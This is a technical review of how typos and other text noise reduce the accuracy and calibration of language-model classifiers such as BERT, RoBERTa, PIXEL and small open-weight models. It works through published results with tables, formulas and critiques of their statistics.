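### Why typos in informative words do more harm

In the shop example with its invented probabilities, the raw score for refund on the clean message is 2.5 higher than the score for account access. Misspelling "charged" cuts this lead to about 1.0. Misspelling "refund" as well puts refund 1.8 behind, a further drop of 2.8, which is nearly twice the drop from the first typo. A typo in "please" might barely change the gap between the scores, because people say "please" whatever they want.

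Sun and colleagues used the model's gradients to find the words that matter most. A gradient measures how strongly a small change in a word's vector $w$ would affect the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the right answer becomes less probable. If a typo changes the vector to $w'$, then approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_w L \cdot (w' - w)$$

A typo is therefore most harmful when the gradient is large and the new vector is far from the old one. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing "inspire" with three unrelated pieces is a large one. Even so, the gradient was a good guide to which words mattered. The table shows BERT's accuracy on a two-class film review task, starting from 92.9% on clean text.

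| Typos per sentence | Most informative words | Randomly chosen words | Least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

Ten typos in unimportant words harmed the classifier's predictions less than one typo in the most important word. Readers given three seconds for each sentence with five typos noticed an error in 41% of the sentences when the typos were in uninformative words, but in only 19% when they were in informative ones. An employee skimming a message could therefore easily spot a harmless typo and miss one that misleads the classifier.

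An accuracy of 39.3% is odd, because guessing between two classes would give about 50%. Probably only the choice of words was random, not the choice of typos. Sun and colleagues describe a program that tries several typos in the chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the prediction. If it also did this for randomly chosen words, the middle column overstates the harm from ordinary typing.

Kumar and colleagues present their result as stronger because they altered characters at random and still found large losses. With 5% of characters altered, BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.89 to 0.80 on short film reviews and from 0.93 to 0.79 on long ones. With 10% altered, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. They added the noise before splitting the data, so BERT had even trained on misspelt text.

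The two findings are compatible. Altering 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. If a sentence has three informative words of that length, the chance of damaging at least one is $1 - 0.77^3$, or 54%. With 10% of characters altered, it's about 79%. Heavy random noise does harm partly because it usually damages at least one informative word. At the lower rates found in ordinary messages, the effect depends heavily on where the typos fall.

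### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) searches ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for neurons and attention heads that deal with misspellings. A neuron here is a unit that outputs one number for each token, and an attention head is a component that controls how much one token draws on the others.

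The task was to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only definitions that it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. This could turn "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". For comparison, they also split the correctly spelt word into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung". Each neuron's score was

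$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}})$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version. A high score means that the neuron responds to the misspelling itself and not merely to the extra pieces. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and tested their importance by switching them off. The table gives the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models with one typo per definition.

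| Model | Clean text, all neurons on | Clean text, typo neurons off | Misspelt text, all neurons on | Misspelt text, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered performance by at most two points, so the typo neurons clearly do something important. But switching off the typo neurons did at least as much harm on clean text as on misspelt text, so their name is misleading. The researchers suggest that these neurons also handle grammar and word structure in general.

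The evidence for special "typo heads" is weaker. In the two larger Gemma models, switching them off did less damage than switching off random heads. On misspelt text, the largest model scored 67% with its typo heads off and 33% with the same number of random heads off. Only the smallest model did worse with its typo heads off than with random heads off.

Tsuji and colleagues also conclude, based on earlier research into what the middle layers do, that neurons in those layers fix typos using the wider context. Wang, Gu and colleagues removed the context and found little effect, which is more direct evidence, though they used a different task. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on a single task, and their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted, so it's too early to base a repair on these neurons.

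### Models that read characters, pixels or bytes

One way to avoid the harm from fragmentation is to remove the subword tokenizer. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) replaces BERT's table of word pieces with a small network that builds one vector for each word from its characters. A misspelt word then stays in one piece, and its vector can resemble that of the correct spelling.

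MedNLI is a medical test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On clean text, CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead of a comparable BERT. With 40% of the test words misspelt, it was about five points ahead. It kept an advantage when both models had trained on misspelt text, but it still got worse as noise increased. It also took 55 hours to pre-train, compared with 26.5 for BERT.

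PIXEL goes further and reads text as an image divided into small patches. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026), Tang, Xia and colleagues compared it with BERT on SST-2, a film review task with two classes, and MNLI, which has the same three classes as MedNLI but covers general English. They trained both models on clean examples and tested them on texts with typos added by MulTypo, the keyboard-based generator. With typos in 40% of words, BERT's input grew by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%. BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%.

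PIXEL clearly degrades more gracefully, meaning that it loses less as noise increases. But it starts from much lower scores.

| Model | SST-2, clean | SST-2, 10% typos | SST-2, 40% typos | MNLI, clean | MNLI, 10% typos | MNLI, 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% | 87.5% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 58.1% |
| PIXEL | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.8% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 77.4% | 67.2% |

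PIXEL beats BERT only on SST-2 at the 40% rate, which is far higher than most people produce. RoBERTa, which also uses a subword tokenizer, beats PIXEL at every rate on both tasks. RoBERTa is therefore the best choice of the three for misspelt English.

A weak model can also look robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. The smallest PIXEL model lost only half a point on MNLI, but its clean accuracy was 36.4%, barely better than guessing among three classes. This doesn't account for the main PIXEL model's result. At the 40% rate on MNLI, that model lost about 15% of its accuracy above guessing, while BERT lost 42%.

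PIXEL is also harder to train. In one experiment on MNLI, nine of ten runs succeeded, but none did after a small increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. All of BERT's runs succeeded at both learning rates. The two models also differ in architecture and training objective, so Tang and colleagues can't attribute all of PIXEL's robustness to reading pixels.

Two studies control for such differences better. Tao and colleagues gave the same additional training to CANINE, which reads characters, and to three subword models. With 10% of characters altered, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score on sentence similarity, and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of clean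 accuracy that each model lost on two groups of errors in English.

| Tokenizer | Typos, scanning and spacing errors | Spelling and grammar errors |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 14% | 4% |
| TokenMonster (subwords) | 10% | 8% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 11% |

Reading bytes helped a lot with spelling and grammar errors, but hardly at all with the group that includes typos. TokenMonster, with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, did better on that group but was less accurate on clean text. The researchers suspect it did better because it represents the same word more consistently, for example with or without a space in front. The benefit of small units may also depend on the language. In a Korean test of whether one sentence follows from another, *KOMBO* (2026) found that subword models were highly vulnerable to typos, while models that read characters or individual letters declined gradually.

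Bytes also make the input much longer. Both versions were trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the ByT5 version and 471 gigabytes for the version with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Switching a classifier to bytes would therefore make it process nearly five times as many units per message, including messages without typos.

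## How much accuracy noise costs

A small loss of accuracy as noise increases doesn't guarantee high accuracy on noisy text. Typos reduced PIXEL's accuracy less than RoBERTa's, but PIXEL remained less accurate.

### Measuring the loss

If $A(r)$ is a model's accuracy at noise rate $r$, and $A(0)$ its accuracy on clean text, there are two simple ways to state the loss:

$$\text{absolute drop} = A(0)-A(r) \qquad\qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A(0)-A(r)}{A(0)}$$

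A 2021 test shows how far robustness and accuracy can diverge. Moradi and Samwald had models sort 500 questions, such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?", into 50 classes. They then inserted one wrong letter into each question. The table compares BERT with ELMo, an older model that builds its word vectors from characters.

| | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Score on clean text | 90.4% | 84.8% |
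| Score with one inserted letter | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Absolute drop | 13.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Relative drop | 14.4% | 5.2% |
| Errors, compared with clean text | 2.4 times as many | 1.3 times as many |

ELMo is the weaker model on clean text but the stronger one on noisy text. Its lead on noisy text is only 15 questions, which could be partly luck. But it also loses 43 fewer questions to noise than the other model does, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

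BERT is still the better choice for most users, because in practice only some questions contain a typo. If a share $s$ of the questions contains this kind of error, BERT's expected score is $90.4 - 13.0s$ and ELMo's is $84.8 - 4.4s$. BERT is therefore more accurate unless $s$ exceeds $5.6/8.6$, or about 65%.

Both measures can mislead when tasks have different numbers of classes. In tests with the typo generator MulTypo, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that typos hurt language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) less than mathematics. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference, a relative drop of 23%, and from 53.8% to 38.8% on mathematics, a relative drop of 28%.

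But inference has three classes, so a model that guesses still gets about 33%, while guessing gets almost nothing in mathematics. If $g$ is the score from guessing, a fairer measure is

$$\frac{A(0)-A(r)}{A(0)-g}$$

Relative to its results at a 10% typo rate, Gemma lost a larger share of its above-guessing score on inference (56%) than on mathematics (28%).

### Which noise did most damage to older models

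Moradi and Samwald's study is still useful for comparing types of noise, though its models are several generations old. The table gives scores on the same questions, each with at most one change.

| Change | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Repeat a word | 89.3% | 82.8% |
| Change a verb's tense | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| Use a singular verb for a plural one, or the reverse | 88.2% | 83.6% |
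| Replace a letter with a keyboard neighbour | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Delete a word | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Reorder a few words | 74.5% | 62.9% |
| Use synonyms | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Use a common misspelling | 58.4% | 61.9% |

Repeating a word or changing a tense lowers accuracy only slightly, probably because the words that reveal the type of question are still there. Deletions, synonyms and misspellings can remove or change those words. Common misspellings may lower accuracy more than random typos because lists of them mostly contain longer words, which tend to carry more of the meaning than "is" or "the".

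The scores for deletion and synonyms come from only 200 hand-checked questions each, so their margin of error is about six points either way. The effect of noise also depends on the task. Repeating a word lowered BERT's score by 1.1 points here, but by 9.5 points on finding names in a text.

A model that handles one type of noise well can handle another badly. ELMo lost much less accuracy than BERT when letters were inserted, but more when words were reordered. Training on something that resembles the noise seems to help. XLNet, which learned by predicting words in many different orders, lost 8.9 points when words were reordered, compared with 14.6 for RoBERTa.

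The study is less useful for seeing how the loss grows with the number of edits. Averaged over the seven character-level changes, BERT lost 15.8 points with one edit per question and only 18.3 with up to four. If each edit had made the same share of the remaining correct answers wrong, BERT would have lost about 48 points with four edits. But four was a maximum, and a short question may contain only one word with a common misspelling, so many questions may have received fewer edits.

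A study with a range of noise rates gives a clearer curve. In a 2021 follow-up to their work on BERT, Kumar and colleagues replaced up to 25% of characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, in both the training and the test data. These are the F1 scores on short and long film reviews:

| Characters replaced | BERT, short | RoBERTa, short | BERT, long | RoBERTa, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
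| 5% | 0.880 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 10% | 0.847 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.905 |
| 15% | 0.804 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.872 |
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.781 | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| 25% | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.805 |

The models steadily lose about three to four points of accuracy for every additional 5% of characters corrupted. RoBERTa falls behind BERT on short reviews at the two highest noise rates, but only by about a point, on a test set of 872 reviews.

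These losses are far smaller than those in the original study, which reported that BERT's score on long reviews fell to 0.62 with 10% of characters altered. In the follow-up, BERT scored 0.88 on the same dataset with the same method of adding noise. The follow-up doesn't explain the difference. When two studies by overlapping teams differ this much, neither gives a reliable estimate of how far a given error rate will lower a classifier's score.

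### A test of 41 recent models

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, from July 2026, tested 41 generative models with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters. The test used 500 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, which has 60 classes and averages about seven words per request. Each model received the list of classes and had to write the name of the right one, without seeing any examples.

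The researchers then added typos, converted the requests to lowercase, removed punctuation or swapped adjacent words. They focused on the 28 models whose accuracy on the unaltered requests was above 30%. Typos lowered accuracy the most by far, and the size of the loss varied widely between models.

The table lists the losses from typos as relative drops in accuracy, although the paper calls them percentage points. The paper's figures range from 1.3 to 25.9 for the models it names. Accuracy on 500 requests can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so a loss of 1.3 points is impossible. All four named losses match exactly when read as relative drops.

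| Model | Right on clean text | Relative drop | Right with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 359 (71.8%) | 11.7% | 317 (63.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 321 (64.2%) | 6.9% | 299 (59.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 312 (62.4%) | 1.3% | 308 (61.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 259 (51.8%) | 25.9% | 192 (38.4%) |

The researchers recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with typos because its accuracy drops the least. But if the drops are relative, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still gets nine more requests right than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though typos make it get 42 more wrong than before. That nine-request difference could be chance, but there is no evidence here that the model with the smaller drop is the better choice.

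The test used a single random set of typos, and the paper doesn't state the typo rate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's net loss of four requests could easily have been zero or ten with different typos. Some of DeepSeek's large loss may have come from cut-off answers rather than misreading. The models could write at most 20 tokens, and a smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because it used them all on reasoning before answering. Typos may have made the larger model reason for longer and reach the limit too.

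Swapping adjacent words caused an average drop of 2.2%, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Lowercasing had exactly zero effect on all 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lowercase and the test changed nothing. The researchers instead conclude that lowercase text is not a problem for this task.

Delaunay provides better evidence on this point. He lowercased texts and removed their punctuation in one step. This changed 0.9% to 6.0% of the decisions, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by at most four points.

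### Model size and training

Delaunay's audit from November 2026 also measures flips, the share of decisions that change when the text does. A flip isn't always a loss. Suppose noise turns $b$ right answers wrong, turns $c$ wrong answers right, and changes $w$ wrong answers into other wrong answers. Out of $n$ texts,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c+w}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{absolute drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

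He added typos to 20% of the content words with at least three letters in 450 texts. A third of the texts were notes about emergency patients, which the models had to sort by urgency. The rest were sentence pairs from two language inference tests.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.42 billion | 77.6% | 72.7% | 7.8% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 73.6% | 63.8% | 16.0% |
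| d1-3B | about 3 billion | 92.4% | 81.1% | 13.6% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 94.7% | 91.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one token | 4 billion | 90.9% | 83.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, written probabilities | 4 billion | 91.8% | 81.3% | 14.9% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 95.6% | 91.8% | 6.0% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 91.3% | 83.6% | 10.4% |

Noise changed 72 of Tev1-0.8B's decisions but reduced its right answers by only 44. Some of the other changes cancelled out, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The flip rate therefore overstates the loss of accuracy, but it matters to anyone who needs consistent decisions.

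Delaunay's full results don't support his conclusion that robustness to typos improves steadily with scale. He points to the fall from 16.0% for Tev1-0.8B to 6.0% for Nimble-9B, but Laya, the smallest model, had fewer flips than one of the 9-billion-parameter models, and d1-3B lost more accuracy than Tev1-0.8B.

The two Tev1 models, which share a maker and the Qwen family, give the closest comparison of size alone, and the larger one had half as many flips. But training and how the model is asked to answer matter about as much as size. Tev1-4B, which is Qwen3.5-4B with extra training for typed decisions, had a flip rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.7% for Qwen3.5-4B itself. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose to 14.9% when it had to write out its probabilities instead of choosing an option with one token. Nimble-9B and Clef-Flash-9B also share a family and a size, but their flip rates are 6.0% and 10.4%.

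The MulTypo tests lead to a similar conclusion. They cover nine model sizes from three families, with and without training to follow instructions. The table gives the relative drops for the instruction-trained versions with one typo per ten words.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
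| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The smallest Gemma model fell from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1, a loss of a little over two points each. The smallest and largest OLMo models each lost about 1.7. Larger models seem more robust in two of the three families mostly because they start from higher scores, which makes the relative drop smaller. These scores average language inference with mathematics, translation and multiple-choice questions, so they are only a rough guide to classification.

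Instruction training raised scores on clean text, but noise often lowered them by as much as before, or more. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce these losses either.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial models. The largest model in the MulTypo tests has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in both the 41-model study and Delaunay's typo comparison has 9 billion. The effect of size is uneven even within this range, so extending the trend to much larger models would be guesswork.

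### Encoders and generative classifiers

The models compared so far differ in both design and training data. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in training data by training every model from scratch on the same nine datasets, which include news, tweets and film reviews.

They compared an encoder, which turns a text directly into class probabilities, with four models that learn to produce or restore text:

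- **Label first** puts each possible label before the text and chooses the one that makes the text most probable.
- **Label last** reads the text and then predicts the label as the next token.
- **Masked** fills in a hidden label, much as BERT fills in hidden words during its first stage of training.
- **Diffusion** learns to restore texts in which more and more tokens are hidden.

Robustness here means the amount of noise needed to lower a model's F1 score by 10%, rather than the loss at a fixed noise level, so a higher number means a more robust model. One type of noise dropped random tokens, and the other replaced random tokens with random ones from the vocabulary.

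| Model | Dropped, 6 layers | Dropped, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The encoder and the diffusion model were the most robust overall, and they differed little. All the averages are consistent with noise having been raised in steps of ten percentage points. If it was, a gap of 1.1 points in the table equals a difference of one step on one of the nine datasets, and the smaller gaps mean very little.

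The difference is clearest between the encoder and the label-last model, which classifies much like a chatbot that answers with a class name. The label-last model reached a 10% loss when 21% to 22% of tokens were replaced, while the encoder reached it at 32% to 38%. Kasa and colleagues suggest that the label-last model does worse because it predicts the label directly from the corrupted text.

Every model performed better with missing tokens than with wrong ones. This matters because typos often turn a familiar word into unrelated fragments. But random tokens are not the same as typos, and none of these models had the general pretraining that BERT and Qwen receive. Laya's low flip rate is consistent with an advantage for encoders, but Laya is only one model. The results justify including an encoder when comparing models for noisy text, but not assuming that it will perform best.

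Doubling the number of layers didn't reliably make the models more robust to noise. The 12-layer encoder withstood slightly more dropped tokens than the 6-layer one, but fewer replaced tokens. The masked model got worse at handling both dropped and replaced tokens.

### Redundant cues and longer texts

The models in that comparison could often lose a third to a half of their input tokens before their scores fell by 10%. In Moradi and Samwald's test, however, deleting a single word from each short question lowered BERT's score by about 15 points. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that a news article or film review contains several clues to its class, while a short question may contain only one.

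Suppose a message contains three informative words, and each independently has a 20% chance of being unreadable. If any one of them is enough to identify the class, the classifier fails only when all three are unreadable, which has a probability of $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If it needs all three, the same noise makes it fail with a probability of $1-0.8^3$, or 49%.

Delaunay's results for Tev1-0.8B vary as this predicts. The table gives the flip rate, with the change in accuracy in brackets. e-SNLI contains ordinary sentence pairs. HANS contains pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, so classifying them correctly depends on the exact sentence structure.

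| Content words with typos | e-SNLI | HANS | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% (−2.0 points) | 0% (0.0) | 1% (+0.7) |
| 10% | 9% (−6.7) | 13% (−2.0) | 4% (0.0) |
| 20% | 17% (−12.0) | 28% (−16.0) | 3% (−1.3) |

On HANS, neither the decisions nor the calibration changed at all at the 5% noise level, which suggests that the sentences were so short that 5% of their content words rounded down to no typos. The result therefore probably doesn't show that the classifier is robust.

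Accuracy on the patient notes barely changed, even at the highest noise rate. Delaunay explains that the notes contain redundant clinical cues, so some survive. One note describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech". Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and removing any single word lowered this by less than 0.01.

Redundancy is a convincing explanation for the small loss, but there are reasons for some caution about its size. The breakdown by type of text covers only Tev1-0.8B, which got just 62% of the full set of patient notes right on clean text. A model that already misses much of the evidence has less accuracy to lose when typos damage that evidence. The notes are also artificial, built from filler sentences and planted symptoms. Removing capitals and punctuation flipped 11% of the decisions on them, nearly four times as many as the heaviest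 typos did, although accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

Longer texts tend to contain more redundant cues, but length predicts accuracy loss less reliably than redundancy does. In the 2021 follow-up by Kumar and colleagues, all four models lost less accuracy on long reviews than on short ones when 5% or 10% of characters were wrong. At the 10% rate, RoBERTa lost 4.2 points on long reviews and 6.8 on short ones. The original study found the opposite for BERT.

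### Differences between languages

The MulTypo tests also compare languages. These are the relative drops with one typo for every ten words, where a minus sign means that the score rose:

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
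| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

The researchers conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training data and the Latin alphabet. This holds on average, but Greek, which has its own alphabet, does about as well as German and French, and Qwen lost more in English than in Russian. OLMo lost little in Bengali, but its score on clean text there was only 20.3, compared with 57.5 in English, so the small loss isn't a sign of robustness.

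Typos can't really have improved Gemma's English, so its 2% gain roughly shows how much these figures vary by chance. The languages also weren't all tested on the same mix of tasks, which could explain some of the differences between them. A company whose customers write in Hindi or Bengali should still expect larger losses than English results suggest, and measure them separately.

### Clean accuracy as a guide

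A model's accuracy on clean text poorly predicts how much accuracy it will lose to noise, as the results for BERT and Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed. In Delaunay's comparison, d1-3B had the third-highest accuracy on clean text and the largest loss.

Accuracy on clean text is a better predictor of which model will be most accurate after the noise. Delaunay's two best models on clean text were also the two best with typos, and his two worst remained the worst. The order changed mainly among the four models in between, whose clean scores were within two points of each other. When two models are that close on clean text, a test with typos is likely to separate them. For example, d1-3B and Clef-Flash-9B were about one point apart on clean text, but with typos the one that had been behind was more than two points ahead.

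## What noise does to calibration

Losing accuracy on misspelt messages would be less of a problem if a classifier's confidence fell by the same amount, because the software could then pass more of those messages to an employee. Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of right answers, decides whether this works. For a perfectly calibrated classifier,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

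Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the correct class, and $C$ is the confidence. The definition applies only to groups of predictions, so a single message is not enough to check calibration.

### Expected calibration error

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, usually ten or fifteen of equal width. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, the expected calibration error is

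$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The table applies this to 100 invented messages, before and after somebody adds typos.

| Text | Messages | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 0.95 | 76 | 95% | 0 |
| Clean | 20 | 0.65 | 13 | 65% | 0 |
| Noisy | 70 | 0.95 | 56 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Noisy | 30 | 0.65 | 15 | 50% | 0.15 |

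The ECE is 0 on the clean text and $0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.15$ on the noisy text. The noise moved ten messages to the lower confidence level, but this lowered the classifier's average confidence only from 0.89 to 0.86, while its accuracy fell from 89% to 71%.

ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. To find the direction, Delaunay also subtracts accuracy from average confidence. The result here is +0.15, so the classifier is overconfident.

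### Why confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A classifier's confidence depends on how far the highest class score is above the others, whichever class has it. Noise that shifts the scores at random can therefore change many answers without lowering confidence much.

Suppose a calibrated two-class classifier gives a group of clean messages log-odds of 2 in favour of its answer, a confidence of 0.88. Typos then raise the log-odds by 3 in half of the messages and lower them by 3 in the other half, regardless of the right answer. In the first half, the classifier keeps its answers, which are still right 88% of the time, but its confidence rises to 0.99. In the second half, the log-odds fall to −1, so it switches to the other class with a confidence of 0.73 and is right only 12% of the time. Across both halves, its average confidence is 0.86, almost the same as before, but its accuracy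 has fallen from 88% to 50%.

Real typos also remove evidence, which tends to bring the scores closer together and lower confidence. If that were their only effect, confidence might fall as fast as accuracy. But a misspelling often produces unrelated word pieces that can act as false evidence, and training only on clean text doesn't teach a classifier to give them less weight. This is probably the main reason confidence falls too slowly, although the studies in this section measured the result and didn't test the explanation.

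### BERT and RoBERTa under four types of noise

Zhang and colleagues describe their 2023 study as the first on calibration in noisy text classification. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for three tasks:

- **QNLI** asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It has two classes and 5,465 test examples.
- **AG-News** sorts news articles into four topics, with 7,600 test examples.
- **Emotion** sorts tweets into six emotions, with 4,000 test examples.

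Four TextAttack generators (CharSwap, EDA, WordNet and Embedding), each applied at five intensities, produced 20 noisy versions of each test set. The most detailed results are for BERT on the Emotion dataset with CharSwap, which garbles letters.

| Nominal noise | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.13% | 0.020 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 83.53% | 0.099 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 67.78% | 0.220 | 0.90 |
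| 30% | 51.60% | 0.291 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 37.25% | 0.321 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 31.15% | 0.301 | 0.61 |

The study doesn't report average confidence, but the other two columns put a limit on it. Overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out in the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, but they can't cancel out in the ECE. The overall difference is therefore never larger than the ECE:

$$\bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \text{ECE}
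\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

Expected calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy when no bin is underconfident. If that was the case throughout, BERT's average confidence fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, a drop of 34 points, while its accuracy fell by 62 points.

On the same assumption, BERT's confidence responded least to the lightest noise. From clean text to 10% noise, accuracy fell by 9.6 points and confidence by only 1.7. From 20% to 30%, accuracy fell by 16 points and confidence by 9. Slight damage is far more common than severe damage in real messages, and even at 10%, the most realistic noise level, the ECE was five times its clean value.

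At the last step, the ECE improves from 0.321 to 0.301 even though accuracy falls by another six points, because confidence begins to fall faster than accuracy. A team that tracked only the ECE would think the classifier had recovered slightly, when it was wrong more often than at any earlier step. In the extreme case, a classifier that gets no information from the text and gives each of six equally common emotions a probability of one sixth has an ECE of zero.

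### Differences between tasks, models and noise types

The next table gives the ECE for each task, averaged over all four noise types and all five intensities.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| AG-News | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Emotion | 0.217 | 0.244 |

RoBERTa often lost less accuracy than BERT in the earlier studies of typos, but here it was no better calibrated, and it was somewhat worse on Emotion. Calibration error may be low on AG-News because news articles contain redundant cues, which help preserve accuracy and so limit the gap between confidence and accuracy.

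Noise caused only part of this error. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number. That number is above 1 if the model is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. On clean text, it was about 1.5 for both models on QNLI, and 1.7 for BERT and 1.5 for RoBERTa on AG-News, so both models were clearly overconfident before any noise was added. BERT's number on Emotion was 1.03, which means it was barely overconfident there, so that result is a much better measure of the effect of noise.

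CharSwap reduced BERT's accuracy on Emotion the most, and EDA reduced it the least. The study compares the ECE of the noise types only after correcting the confidence, so it doesn't establish which type is worst for the calibration of an unmodified model. Embedding noise, which replaces words with near-synonyms, lowered BERT's accuracy more than EDA did but caused a smaller relative rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. This suggests that near-synonyms could cause errors that the model's uncertainty doesn't fully reflect, perhaps because the replacements are correctly spelt words. But some replacements also change the meaning of the tweet, in which case the old label may be wrong and BERT's confidence justified.

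### How bins and small samples distort ECE

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier makes 50 predictions at 0.91, of which 48 are right, and 50 at 0.99, of which 47 are right. If one bin covers everything from 0.9 to 1, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. If narrower bins separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.05. For this reason, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) warn in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* that binning underestimates the calibration error of models whose confidence can take any value. Zhang and colleagues and Delaunay used ten bins, while Brom and Weigang used fifteen, so small differences between their figures mean little.

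Small samples, by contrast, tend to inflate ECE. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a bin will rarely match the bin's average confidence exactly, and ECE counts every chance deviation as an error. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated the ECE a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance. They used the 95th percentile as the upper limit, which was about 0.05 for 681 texts and 0.20 for 25. A company that tests its classifier on 25 misspelt messages could therefore measure an ECE of 0.15 even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

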